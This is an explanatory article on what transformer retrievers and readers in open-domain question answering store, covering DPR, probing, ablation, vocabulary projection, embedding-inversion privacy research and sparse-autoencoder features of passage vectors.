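# What Transformer Retrieval and Reading Models Store and How They Filter Passages

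## The retrieve-and-read pipeline and the charge that it is a black box

Open-domain question answering means finding the answer to an ordinary-language question in a large body of text, with no hint about which document contains it. It took shape in 1999, when the Text REtrieval Conference, a long-running series of search evaluations, asked entrants to find answers in a collection of news articles. Most systems since 2017 have divided the job between two programs. A retriever searches the collection for a few passages that may contain the answer, and a reader uses the question and those passages to produce the answer. When the reader is a large language model, people call the arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

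Both programs are now usually Transformers, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT and Claude. Engineers choose a Transformer's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model does. In their survey of the field, *Retrieving and Reading*, Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2021) objected that systems built on such models act like a "black box" because nobody can say what knowledge they have stored or which of it produced a given answer. This objection applies to some parts of the pipeline much more than to others.

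### From a question to an answer

Many later papers start from DPR, a retriever that Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*. Their collection was the English Wikipedia as of 20 December 2018. They removed tables, lists and infoboxes, split the remaining text into blocks of 100 words, and put the article's title at the start of each block, which gave 21,015,324 passages.

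An older search engine would rank these passages with BM25, a formula that counts how often the question's words occur in a passage and gives more weight to words that are rare in the collection. BM25 has trouble when the question and passage use different words. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" The answer is in a passage about Sala Baker, best known for playing the villain Sauron, but the passage doesn't contain the words "bad guy".

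A dense retriever gets around this by turning every text into a vector, a list of numbers, and comparing vectors instead of words. DPR contains two encoders that do the turning, both of them copies of BERT, a Transformer that learned about language by filling in hidden words. One encoder handles questions and the other handles passages. BERT places a special marker in front of each text, and DPR takes the 768 numbers that BERT computes at that marker as the vector for the whole text. A passage's score is the dot product of its vector with the question's vector, which means multiplying the two entry by entry and adding up the results:

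sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p)

Here q is the question, p is the passage, and E_Q and E_P are their encoders. Suppose vectors had two entries instead of 768, and the question's vector were (1, 2) and those of passages A, B and C were (3, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 2). A would score 1×3 + 2×1 = 5, B would score 3 and C would score 4, so the retriever would rank them A, C, B.

Training is what makes such scores useful. Each training example pairs a question with one passage that answers it, p⁺, and several that do not, p₁⁻ to pₙ⁻. The training procedure then adjusts the encoders' weights to reduce this loss:

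L = −log [ e^sim(q, p⁺) / ( e^sim(q, p⁺) + Σⱼ e^sim(q, pⱼ⁻) ) ]

The fraction inside the brackets is a softmax, which turns scores into shares that add up to one. For A, B and C the exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 54.6, so A's share is 148.4 out of 223.1, or about 0.67. If A is the right passage, the loss is about 0.41. If B is the right passage, its share is only 0.09 and the loss is about 2.4. The next adjustment then raises B's score relative to the others, a method researchers call contrastive training.

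The choice of wrong passages matters a good deal. DPR trained on batches of 128 questions and reused the other questions' correct passages as wrong ones, which adds almost no computation. It also added one hard negative per question, a passage that BM25 ranked highly but that lacked the answer. Sciavolino (2021), in *Towards Universal Dense Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, counts 255 wrong passages per question. The loss rewards only scoring the correct passage above the wrong ones. It has no term for facts, topics or reasons, so anything the encoders represent is there because it helped separate right passages from wrong ones or because BERT had already learned it.

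On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, DPR put a passage containing the answer among its top 20 for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, DPR scored 63.2% and BM25 scored 68.8%. The people who wrote SQuAD's questions had the passage in front of them and tended to reuse its words, which suits BM25's word-counting formula.

Retrieval is fast because the system encodes questions and passages separately. A passage's vector does not depend on the question, so the system computes all 21 million passage vectors once and stores them in an index. When a question arrives, it has to compute only one new vector. The drawback is that the network never processes the question and a passage together, so the system compares them only through a single dot product. Some systems therefore add a reranker, which takes the question and a passage together as input and gives the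 pair a relevance score. This allows a much finer comparison but takes too much computation to run on millions of passages, so the reranker scores only the retriever's shortlist.

The reader comes last. DPR's own reader is extractive, meaning that it picks out a stretch of a retrieved passage as the answer. A generative reader writes the answer word by word; one well-known design, Fusion-in-Decoder, encodes each passage separately and then draws on all of them while writing. Sciavolino expresses the whole pipeline as a product of two probabilities:

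P(a | q) = P(p | q) · P(a | q, p)

The first factor is the chance of retrieving passage p for the question, and the second is the chance that the reader gives answer a from that passage. If the retriever gives the right passage a probability of 0.67 and the reader then answers correctly with probability 0.9, the product is about 0.60. Sciavolino concludes that retrieval sets a strict upper bound on the system's performance, since irrelevant passages make a correct answer impossible. The bound holds for an extractive reader but not for a generative one, which can sometimes answer correctly from its own weights when the passages are useless.

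Karpukhin and colleagues call the retriever's output a "filter set". The term fits because a retriever that returns 20 passages out of 21 million discards all but about one in a million before the reader starts.

### What the objection says

Zhu and colleagues raise the black-box problem while discussing how a system can draw on knowledge beyond the text it is given. This knowledge can be explicit, in a knowledge base such as DBpedia or Freebase, which stores facts as triplets that a person can read. They acknowledge that knowledge bases are incomplete, go out of date and take a lot of labour to build. The knowledge can also be implicit, in the weights of a language model trained on huge amounts of text. Their examples include BERT, which both retrievers and readers already used, and GPT-2, which could answer some questions without a passage. They compare "such systems" to a "black box" and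 think hardly anyone could establish exactly which knowledge the model contains, or which part of it went into a given answer. They add that real-world applications need the interpretability these systems lack.

"Such systems" is ambiguous. It directly follows the sentence about GPT-2, which has no retriever, but the paragraph as a whole concerns every pretrained model in a question-answering system. On either reading, the criticism is about knowledge stored in the model's weights. Zhu and colleagues do not call Wikipedia passages opaque, and they offer no experiment to support the remark. In a related point elsewhere in the survey, they say that when a retriever searches in several steps, people can easily understand and control follow-up queries in plain words, but not those in vector form.

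The objection combines three claims that could be true or false separately: nobody can tell what a model has stored, nobody can tell what went into a particular answer (and so what the system filtered out), and this ignorance hinders real use. The survey mentions only what went into the answer, but that is hard to separate from filtering in a system that discards nearly everything it searches. A complete catalogue of the facts in a reader's weights would settle what the model has stored, but not which of those facts produced a particular answer. An engineer might show that deleting one passage changes the answer without knowing what else the model has stored. Whether opacity hinders real use depends on what companies and their customers require, which research on the network's internals cannot establish.

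Others at the time considered retrieve-and-read systems the interpretable option. *Designing a Minimal Retrieve-and-Read System for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Yang and Seo, 2021) lists interpretability as an inherent benefit of the design, along with the ease of adding, removing or editing knowledge. The comparison is with closed-book models, which answer from weights alone and have no passages to inspect. In a retrieve-and-read system, anyone can open the passage about Sala Baker, check it and correct it. Yang and Seo thought this often made such systems the better choice for real products, which is close to the opposite of Zhu and colleagues' worry.

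The two papers disagree less than this suggests. Both treat knowledge in weights as hard to inspect, but Yang and Seo had in mind the text that a system consults, while Zhu and colleagues had in mind the networks that retrieve and read it. A retrieved passage shows what the reader model received, but not whether the model used it, since the model may have ignored the passage and produced the same answer from its weights. The passage also doesn't show why the retriever preferred it to 21 million others.

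A fact can therefore sit in three places: the passage collection, the retriever's weights and the reader's weights. Yang and Seo's inventory of a DPR system lists 13 GB of text, 0.8 GB of retriever and 0.4 GB of reader. The index of passage vectors is the largest item, at 61 GB, but the retriever can recompute it from the text. Most of the text contributed little to accuracy on their benchmark. When Yang and Seo trained a classifier to discard passages unlikely to answer any question, it kept 5.8% of the collection, and accuracy fell by only 2.72 points.

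In the villain example, the passage states that Baker played Sauron. For the passage to rank near the top, the retriever's weights must hold a link between "bad guy" and "villain", or perhaps between Sauron and villainy. The reader's weights may already hold the whole fact from pretraining. If someone deletes the passage and the system still answers "Sala Baker", the collection did not hold the only copy of the fact, and editing the collection gives less control over answers than it appears to.

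### Inside a Transformer

To test the claims about storage and use, researchers look at a Transformer's intermediate results. The network splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector for each one, called its hidden state. Layer after layer updates these vectors. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update as a running sum (leaving out some rescaling):

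new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

Because every component adds its own contribution to the total, a researcher can isolate one contribution and ask what difference it makes.

Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give the other tokens and adds a weighted mixture of their information to that token's hidden state. In a reranker or a reader, this lets a word in the question affect the hidden state of a word in the passage. This cannot happen in DPR because the question and passage go through separate encoders.

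Feed-forward layers work on each token separately, and they are where many researchers have looked for stored facts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the formula for such a layer resembles a lookup:

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

The layer takes the dot product of the hidden state x with each row of K, called a "key". The function f sets negative results to zero. Each remaining result scales the matching row of V, called a "value", and the layer adds up the scaled values. The retriever's arithmetic is much the same, since it also matches by dot product and returns what is stored with each match.

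Geva and colleagues tested the idea on a 16-layer language model with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. They sampled 160 keys, found the 25 snippets of training text that matched each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. A key in the first layer matched text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer matched text about television shows. The values were harder to read. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked next word agreed with the word that followed the snippet that best matched its key up to 3.5% of the time, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

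"Text about television shows" is a pattern, though, not a fact. Single pairs also didn't usually determine a layer's output. A typical input activated hundreds of pairs per layer, and in at least roughly 68% of cases the layer's top prediction matched none of its individual values. The key-value view has nonetheless held up in newer models. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) examined models including Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and found feed-forward pairs about as easy to interpret as the output of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break hidden states into describable features.

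### Three ways to test what a network holds and uses

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's hidden states without changing the network. To test whether a passage's vector records that the passage mentions a date, a researcher would collect vectors from passages with and without dates, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. High accuracy is evidence that the information can be extracted from the vectors, but low accuracy is weaker evidence that it is absent, because the probe may be too simple to find it. A very flexible probe can score well on noise, so Barez and colleagues recommend training the same probe on random labels and reporting the difference in accuracy.

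Even a sound probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe detects. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet a probe recovered tense from one network's sentence vectors with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% when the training data had mixed tenses. These were older networks, not Transformers, and much of the information came from the word vectors they started with. The same problem can arise when probing a retriever built on BERT, because BERT already contains a lot of information from its earlier training. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a study of a language model's errors, a probe on the final layer also found the right answer with 73.9% accuracy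 in trials where the model had given a wrong one.

Ablation tests whether a model uses a component or a piece of information by removing it, often by setting it to zero or to an average value, and measuring how the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied this method to BERT. A probe could identify where phrases begin from BERT's hidden states with 85% accuracy, but erasing that information left BERT's word-prediction accuracy at about 94%. Erasing detailed part-of-speech information cut it to 12%. Part of that drop was general damage, since removing the same number of random directions from the hidden states cut accuracy to 56%. An ablation with no effect is also ambiguous, because the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same result another way.

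Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared probing with ablation in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the hidden state into features, then ranked the features by their alignment with a truthfulness probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only 12 of the top 100 features appeared on both lists. Ablating features from both lists flipped 13 to 27% of the answers, while ablating a matched set that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. On statements not used for the ranking, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. These results cover one model and one task.

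Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the network into another. Suppose a retriever gives a passage a score of 5, and a version of the passage with one key word replaced scores 3. The researcher runs the altered passage again, but overwrites the output of one attention head with its output from the original run. If the score rises to 4.5, that head's output has restored three quarters of the difference:

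recovery = (patched − altered) / (original − altered) = (4.5 − 3) / (5 − 3) = 0.75

This is evidence that the head carries information the score depends on, at least for that pair of passages. The ratio becomes unreliable when the two runs barely differ, and it can fall below 0 or rise above 1. Researchers now apply the method to retrieval. *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (2025) traces information about how often a question's words occur in a passage to a particular group of attention heads, though it also describes how such models reach their decisions as largely unclear. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) follows a signal backwards from the final score, head by head, to reconstruct its path through the network. According to Barez and colleagues, the sets of components researchers assemble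 this way typically explain 60 to 80% of the variance in the behaviour under study.

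## What can be recovered from a passage's vector

DPR turns a 100-word passage into a vector of 768 numbers. The vector takes up more space than the text, roughly 2,900 bytes against 620 according to Yang and Seo's inventory, so it has room for every word of the passage. Whether it retains those words depends on training, which rewards the encoder only for scoring correct passages above wrong ones.

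### Reading a vector as a list of words

When BERT fills in a hidden word, an output layer converts the hidden state at that position into a prediction. The layer gives a probability to each of the roughly 30,000 words and word pieces in BERT's vocabulary:

P(word i) = e^(vᵢ · g(h)) / Σⱼ e^(vⱼ · g(h))

Here h is the hidden state, vᵢ is the vector that BERT stores for word i, and g is a small additional layer. DPR doesn't use the output layer because it needs only the vector. In *What Are You Token About?*, Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022) restored the layer, fed DPR's question and passage vectors into it without further training, and read off the words with the highest probabilities. They call the result a vocabulary projection.

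When BERT's output layer is used to decode the vector of a passage about the Great Lakes, the top 20 words include "lakes", "canada", "freshwater" and "ontario". It wasn't obvious that this would work, because retrieval training had changed the encoders but not the output layer, and BERT had never used that layer to decode a vector for a whole text.

Ram and colleagues then checked where the words shared by a question and its correct passage ranked in such lists, using Natural Questions and leaving out punctuation and very common words. In DPR's passage projections, 53% of these shared words were in the top 20, compared with 8% for BERT before retrieval training. The passage's words in general ranked much lower. Since the passage encoder never receives the question, it has in effect learned to predict which words people will use when they ask about a passage.

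Question projections also contain words that don't appear in the question. When the question was how many judges serve on the Supreme Court, DPR's list included "justices" and the answer, "nine". Some of what a vector contains must therefore come from the encoder's weights rather than the text.

The lists can also miss words that matter. DPR fails to find the right passage for "Where was Michael Jack born?", and "michael" ranks low in that passage's projection even though it is in the title. Ram and colleagues call this "token amnesia". To test whether it accompanies retrieval failures more generally, they took questions for which BM25 had a correct passage in its top five, so the question and passage shared words. They then found the lowest-ranked shared word in each passage's projection. That word typically ranked much lower when DPR missed the passage than when DPR found it. This fits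 the known weakness of dense retrievers on simple questions about rare people and places.

The repair was to put the words back. For every word in the vocabulary, Ram and colleagues searched for a vector that makes the output layer predict that word. They averaged these vectors over the words of a passage, giving rare words more weight as BM25 does, and added the result to the passage's own vector:

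repaired vector = e + λ · e_lex / ‖e_lex‖

In this formula, e is the original vector, e_lex is the weighted average, ‖e_lex‖ is its length, and λ controls how strongly the added words count. The same formula was applied to questions. On EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions about named people, places and things, DPR's top-20 accuracy rose from 49.7% to 65.4%, though BM25 still did better at 71.4%. MPNet, a stronger retriever, rose from 43.1 to 44.1 on BEIR, a collection of retrieval tests from many fields.

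The gain makes the diagnosis useful, but it is weaker evidence that amnesia causes the failures. Adding every word of a text, weighted by rarity, builds something like BM25 into the vectors, which might help a dense retriever whatever caused its failures. The specially constructed word vectors also account for only part of the improvement. On the development questions of EntityQuestions, DPR scored 50.4% without the repair and 65.2% with it, and it still reached 61.8% when Ram and colleagues used BERT's ordinary word vectors instead.

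A list of words also doesn't show how the words relate. An engineer who saw "baker" and "sauron" ranked high could not tell from the list who played whom.

### Testing for one attribute at a time

A probe can look for any attribute that a researcher can label, while projection can only find things that the output layer has a word for. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *MultiContrievers*, used probes to look for the gender and occupation of the people described in passages. They studied Contriever, a retriever that learns without labelled questions by treating two chunks of the same document as a matching pair. They trained it 25 times, each time starting from a different copy of BERT and shuffling the training data differently, which let them separate the usual effects of training from those particular to one run, or "seed".

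Instead of plain accuracy, they measured how far the vectors help to compress the labels:

compression = L_uniform / L_online, where L_uniform = n · log₂ k

L_uniform is the number of bits needed to transmit n labels with k possible values and no other information. For 1,000 biographies and two genders, that is 1,000 bits. L_online is the number needed when a probe, trained on a growing share of the examples, helps predict the next labels. Compression is L_uniform divided by L_online, so it is 10 if L_online is 100 bits, and 1 if the vectors don't help. A probe that needs fewer examples to reach the same accuracy scores higher, so the measure reflects both whether the information is present and how easy it is to extract.

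Gender and occupation were both easier to extract from the retrievers than from the BERT models they were trained from. Depending on the seed, compression was 9 to 47% higher for gender and 19 to 38% higher for occupation, and gender remained easier to extract than occupation. Compression varied a good deal among the BERT models and much less among the 25 retrievers.

The seeds' retrieval results differed, even though every run reached about the same accuracy in training. One seed was the best on Natural Questions and the worst on a set of financial questions. The seed with the highest average came first on only one dataset. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found no correlation between extractability and performance on Natural Questions or on MS MARCO, a set of Bing queries. But the extractability of gender correlated strongly with performance on a subset of questions that specify gender,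 such as one asking for Finland's first female prime minister.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues removed gender information from the vectors to check whether the retrievers used it. They trained a gender classifier, projected the directions it relied on out of the question and passage vectors, and repeated this until gender compression had dropped to 1.4. Retrieval scores fell by 5 points on the gendered questions and stayed the same on questions about people that did not specify gender. So the vectors carried gender for every biography, but it affected the ranking only when the question specified gender. Removal did not close the performance gap between questions about men and questions about women, so they looked for its source in the collection or the questions. The experiment tested one retriever design on English text, and its method removes only what a linear classifier can find.

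### Rebuilding the text

A more ambitious test is to reconstruct the passage itself, which researchers call embedding inversion, "embedding" being another name for a text's vector. Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, set this up as a search for the text whose vector best matches the target:

x̂ = the text x that maximises cos(φ(x), e)

Here e is the target vector and φ is the encoder. The cosine is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1, so a value of 1 means they point in the same direction. The attacker cannot see inside the encoder but can run any text through it.

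Nobody can try every possible text, so the program Vec2Text makes a guess and corrects it. One Transformer writes a first guess from the target vector alone. Vec2Text runs the guess through the encoder to get its vector. A second Transformer receives the target vector, the guess's vector, the difference between them and the words of the guess, and writes a corrected text. Vec2Text repeats the process from the corrected text, for up to 50 rounds. The strongest version of the program keeps several candidates each round, choosing those whose vectors are closest to the target.

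One example is a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had his name and country right but put his birth in Erlangen on 11 August 1974, and its vector had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the target vector. The second guess corrected the year and added the glass art. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact.

Vec2Text exactly recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages that were cut to 32 tokens and encoded by GTR-base, a retriever built on the T5 Transformer. Its first guess was never exact. Most of the improvement came from re-encoding the guesses. In a simpler version that followed a single candidate, 50 rounds gave 52.0% exact matches with re-encoding and 4.2% without it. Starting from random tokens instead of a sensible guess hardly changed the result. In clinical notes with invented patient names, Morris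 and colleagues recovered 89% of the full names.

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the 32-token experiment and got 94%. They also tried passwords, where writing plausible English helps an inverter little. They recovered 36% of easy passwords, such as "sandy13", and 4% of hard ones from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 vectors, but none from GTR-base vectors.

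Newer commercial encoders are vulnerable too. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained Vec2Text on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters. They allowed only five rounds and one candidate at a time, and ignored differences in capitalization and surrounding spaces.

| Exact matches | GTR-base | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed |
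|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 9.8% | 7.0% |

GTR-base is also the encoder behind the 92% result, so its low figures here show how much recovery depends on the attacker's effort and the choice of texts. Health instructions may have scored highest because many follow a stock pattern, such as asking for the symptoms of a disease. Elaasar and Lopes ran no test without the target vector, so their figures don't show how much of the recovered text the inverter could have guessed without it.

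Other researchers have reduced the access an attacker needs. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) doesn't require training an inverter in advance. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), a language model proposes sentences while the program learns, query by query, a linear map from its own encoder's vectors to the target encoder's. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) reconstructs text without the repeated re-encoding.

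All of the reconstruction attacks compared in *Embedding Inference Attack* need either access to the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and vectors. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) needed neither in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Their program, vec2vec, translates vectors from an unknown encoder into the space of a known one. It is trained mainly so that the translated vectors are indistinguishable from the known encoder's real ones, translating a vector there and back returns the original, and similarities between vectors stay the same. After translating vectors of 50 Enron emails, they applied an existing inversion method. For some pairs of encoders, GPT-4o judged that the output revealed information from as many as 80% of the emails. This standard is much easier to meet than exact recovery. For example, an email about an expense report awaiting approval came back as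 a garbled phrase about an upcoming expense statement.

These results matter for companies that keep their text private and send only vectors to an outside search service. Morris and colleagues conclude that vectors need the same precautions as the raw text, and Elaasar and Lopes recommend access controls and retention rules suited to the text the vectors came from.

### Longer passages

Exact recovery becomes much rarer as texts get longer. With text-embedding-ada-002, Morris and colleagues recovered 60.9% of texts of about 32 tokens but only 8.0% of texts of about 81, though they still recovered many of the words. On BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlapping word sequences, the reconstructions scored 95.5 for Quora questions averaging 16 tokens and 14.5 for news articles cut off at 128 tokens. DPR's 100-word passages are nearer the long end of this range.

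Some of the decline comes from the inverter rather than the vector. When Seputis and colleagues gave 32-token texts to the inverter trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, it recovered only 4.8% of them exactly, although shorter texts should be easier. A failed reconstruction, like a failed probe, is therefore poor evidence that the information is gone.

*Rep2Text* (2025) measured a similar effect in a language model's hidden state rather than a retriever's vector. The share of matching words fell from 0.46 for 16-token texts to 0.30 for 128-token texts and was no lower at 256 tokens, but recovery of longer word sequences and names kept getting worse. The general topic could still be recovered.

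Some current encoders accept thousands of tokens, but *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) argues that a short answer inside a long document can influence the document's vector so little that the document ranks poorly. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) reports that a document's vector captures whichever segment comes first substantially better than the rest, though the difference is much smaller for English and Chinese. Both findings favour splitting documents into short passages, as DPR does.

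### Why recoverable text need not affect the score

An inverter can use every entry of a passage's vector and any pattern among them, while the retriever uses only the vector's dot product with the question's vector. In the two-entry example from the previous section, the question's vector was (1, 2) and passage A's was (3, 1), for a score of 5. A passage with the vector (1, 2) would also score 1×1 + 2×2 = 5, even though an inverter might produce completely different texts from the two passage vectors. For a given question, the score depends only on how far a passage's vector extends in the direction of the question's vector. In a space of 768 dimensions, the passage vector can therefore change in 767 independent directions without changing the score. Another question's vector points in a different direction, so a detail that doesn't affect the ranking for one question can decide it for another,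 as gender did in Contriever.

Experiments on protecting vectors suggest that much of the recoverable detail has little effect on ranking. When Morris and colleagues added a little random noise to GTR-base vectors, retrieval quality fell by about 2%, while the BLEU score of the reconstructions fell to 13% of its original value. Seputis and colleagues rounded each number in the vectors to 8 bits. On five datasets, a standard ranking score from 0 to 1 changed by at most 0.005. BLEU dropped on all five, for example from 59.1 to 19.0 on a set of arguments and from 35.9 to 27.3 on Quora questions.

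The stable rankings are firmer evidence than the failed reconstructions, because both attacks used inverters trained on unaltered vectors, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that inverters trained on noisy vectors might recover more. But the ranking scores are averages over many questions, so they could hide a few questions whose rankings got worse because a detail, perhaps a rare name, was lost.

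## Breaking passage vectors into describable features

The individual entries of a passage's vector have no obvious meaning. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, tested this on SimLM, a dense retriever whose vectors have 768 entries. For a given entry, they collected nine passages with very high values, added one that didn't belong, and asked a language model to find the intruder. It succeeded 46% of the time, better than the 10% expected from guessing but still poor.

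A common explanation is superposition, in which a network may represent more properties than its vectors have entries by giving each property its own direction, spread across many entries. Researchers can look for these directions with sparse autoencoders. Vocabulary projection translates a vector into words already in BERT's vocabulary, whereas an autoencoder learns new units from the vectors, and someone then has to work out what each unit means.

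### From a vector to a short list of features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions and then rebuilds the vector from that sum:

z = TopK(W_enc · h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Here h is the original vector and z is a much longer list of numbers, one for each feature. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The rebuilt vector ĥ is a fixed vector, b_dec, plus the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its value in z.

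Passage A from the earlier example has the vector (3, 1). If the starting point is zero and the only available directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), describing A takes two features. With a third direction, (0.95, 0.32), one feature with a strength of about 3.16 is enough. An autoencoder has many more directions than dimensions so that each vector needs only a few of them.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

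L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · L_aux

The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt vectors. The second is a small term that discourages features from going permanently unused. Other designs replace TopK with a penalty on the total strength of the features. The loss does not measure whether features are meaningful, but researchers hope that the directions that most compactly describe millions of vectors will match topics or properties that people recognise.

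Park and colleagues trained autoencoders with 24,576 features on SimLM's vectors for 8.8 million passages and half a million questions from MS MARCO. With an average of 32 active features per vector, the squared reconstruction error was 19% of the error from always guessing the average vector. With 128 active features, it was 11%.

They then ranked passages with the rebuilt vectors to see how much this error worsened the ranking. They used MRR@10, in which a question scores 1 point if the first correct passage is at the top, ½ if it is second, and so on down to tenth place, and the points are averaged over all questions. SimLM scored 0.411 with its own vectors, 0.371 with vectors rebuilt from 128 features and 0.328 with vectors rebuilt from 32. The correct passage almost always stayed in the top 1,000, so the error mostly worsened the order near the top.

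Using more features preserves more of the retriever's ranking but makes each feature harder to interpret. In the intruder test, the language model was right 86% of the time for the 32-feature version and 76% for the 128-feature version.

### Giving a feature a name

To describe a feature, Park and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 mini the 30 passages in which it was most active and asked for a summary of one to eight words. For a passage about prices and wages in the 1960s, the top descriptions included "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" and "Economic inflation definition and causes".

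Those features ranked highest only after Park and colleagues multiplied each feature's strength by its rarity, as BM25 does with words. Before that, the feature "Definitions and concept distinctions in text" had a strength of 4.94 in this passage, and the one about 1960 had 0.90. The weighting changed these to 0 and 5.80. Reducing the common feature to 0 makes sense if it is about equally strong in every passage, because then it can't affect their order. But SimLM doesn't apply this weighting when it computes a score, so the adjusted list shows what is distinctive about a passage, not what contributes most to its vector.

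Six graduate students in machine learning tested the descriptions. Given the descriptions for one passage, they picked that passage out of ten 94% of the time. Given a question and two passages with descriptions, they guessed which passage SimLM had ranked higher, with at least 90% accuracy for every type of pair. There was no comparison group without descriptions, so some of this success may have come from reading the passages. The result is more convincing for pairs in which SimLM had ranked the correct passage below 1,000th place and the other in its top 1,000. Choosing the better answer would usually fail for these pairs, but the students were right 92% of the time.

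If features are meaningful units, a search engine should be able to match on them as it matches on words. Park and colleagues indexed each passage by its active features and scored it on the ones it shared with the question, using a formula modelled on BM25. The 128-feature version reached an MRR@10 of 0.368, twice BM25's 0.183, and its index took up 1.27 GB, compared with 26 GB for SimLM. In one example, the question used the word "womb" and the correct passage used "uterus", and a feature for uterine anatomy connected them.

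Feature descriptions can also suggest why a search failed. For "which pathogen depends on living cells", SimLM ranked a passage about immune defences near the top and missed the correct passage, which explains that viruses need a living host. Park and colleagues point out that the question shares an immune-system feature with the wrong passage but lacks the correct passage's feature for viruses that require host cells.

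The paper's figures don't quite support this, though it is plausible. The correct passage shares two strong features with the question, one for pathogens and one for living things. Multiplying each shared feature's listed strengths in the question and the passage, then adding the products, gives about 34.5 for the correct passage and 29.4 for the wrong one, so the listed features favour the passage that SimLM missed.

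Weaker features missing from the list may account for some of the discrepancy. There is also a more general reason why shared features needn't add up to the retriever's score. If the question's features have strengths aᵢ, the passage's have strengths cⱼ, and the directions are dᵢ and dⱼ, the dot product of the rebuilt vectors is

q̂ · p̂ = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ cⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ) + terms involving b_dec

Pairs of different features would add nothing to the sum only if all the directions were at right angles to each other. A 768-dimensional space can have at most 768 such directions, and this autoencoder has 24,576. So a feature active only in the question can still raise or lower a passage's score.

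### Features of tokens instead of passages

A retriever computes a hidden state for every token before it produces the single vector it stores. In *Latent Terms*, Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on these token states, using educational web text and no questions. Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, of which 16 are active for any one token.

To represent a passage, they add up each feature's strength over all the tokens and take the square root. A feature with a strength of 4 on one token and 5 on another gets a weight of √9 = 3. BM25 then treats the features as words and their weights as word counts:

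score(q, p) = Σⱼ wⱼ(q) · IDF(j) · wⱼ(p)(k₁ + 1) / (wⱼ(p) + k₁ · Lₚ)

IDF(j) is larger for features that occur in fewer passages, and Lₚ corrects for the passage's length. The constant k₁ controls how quickly repetition stops adding to the score. With the default k₁ of 8 and a passage of average length (Lₚ = 1), a weight of 3 contributes 3 × 9 / (3 + 8), or about 2.5. This is then multiplied by IDF(j) and the feature's weight in the question.

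Clavié and colleagues tested this on the 15 datasets of BEIR with three retrievers: a version of Contriever trained further on MS MARCO; Nomic, a newer single-vector model; and GTE-ModernColBERT, which keeps a vector for every token. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant passages rank nearer the top. BM25 on ordinary words scored 0.419.

| Average on BEIR | Model's usual scoring | Latent Terms |
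|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 0.415 | 0.474 |
| Nomic | 0.521 | 0.526 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | 0.547 | 0.500 |
| BERT without retrieval training | – | 0.245 |

The BERT row is the control, and its score is roughly half of Contriever's. An autoencoder and BM25 therefore can't produce a good search engine from just any language model. Retrieval training must have changed Contriever's token states in a way that helps, even though the autoencoder never received a question.

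Gemini 3 Pro sorted the features into types. About a third respond to one word, such as "bridge", whatever the context. A tenth cover different ways of expressing one idea, such as "buy" and "purchase", and the rest cover broad topics such as archaeology. Clavié and colleagues checked 500 of these labels by hand and agreed with all of them.

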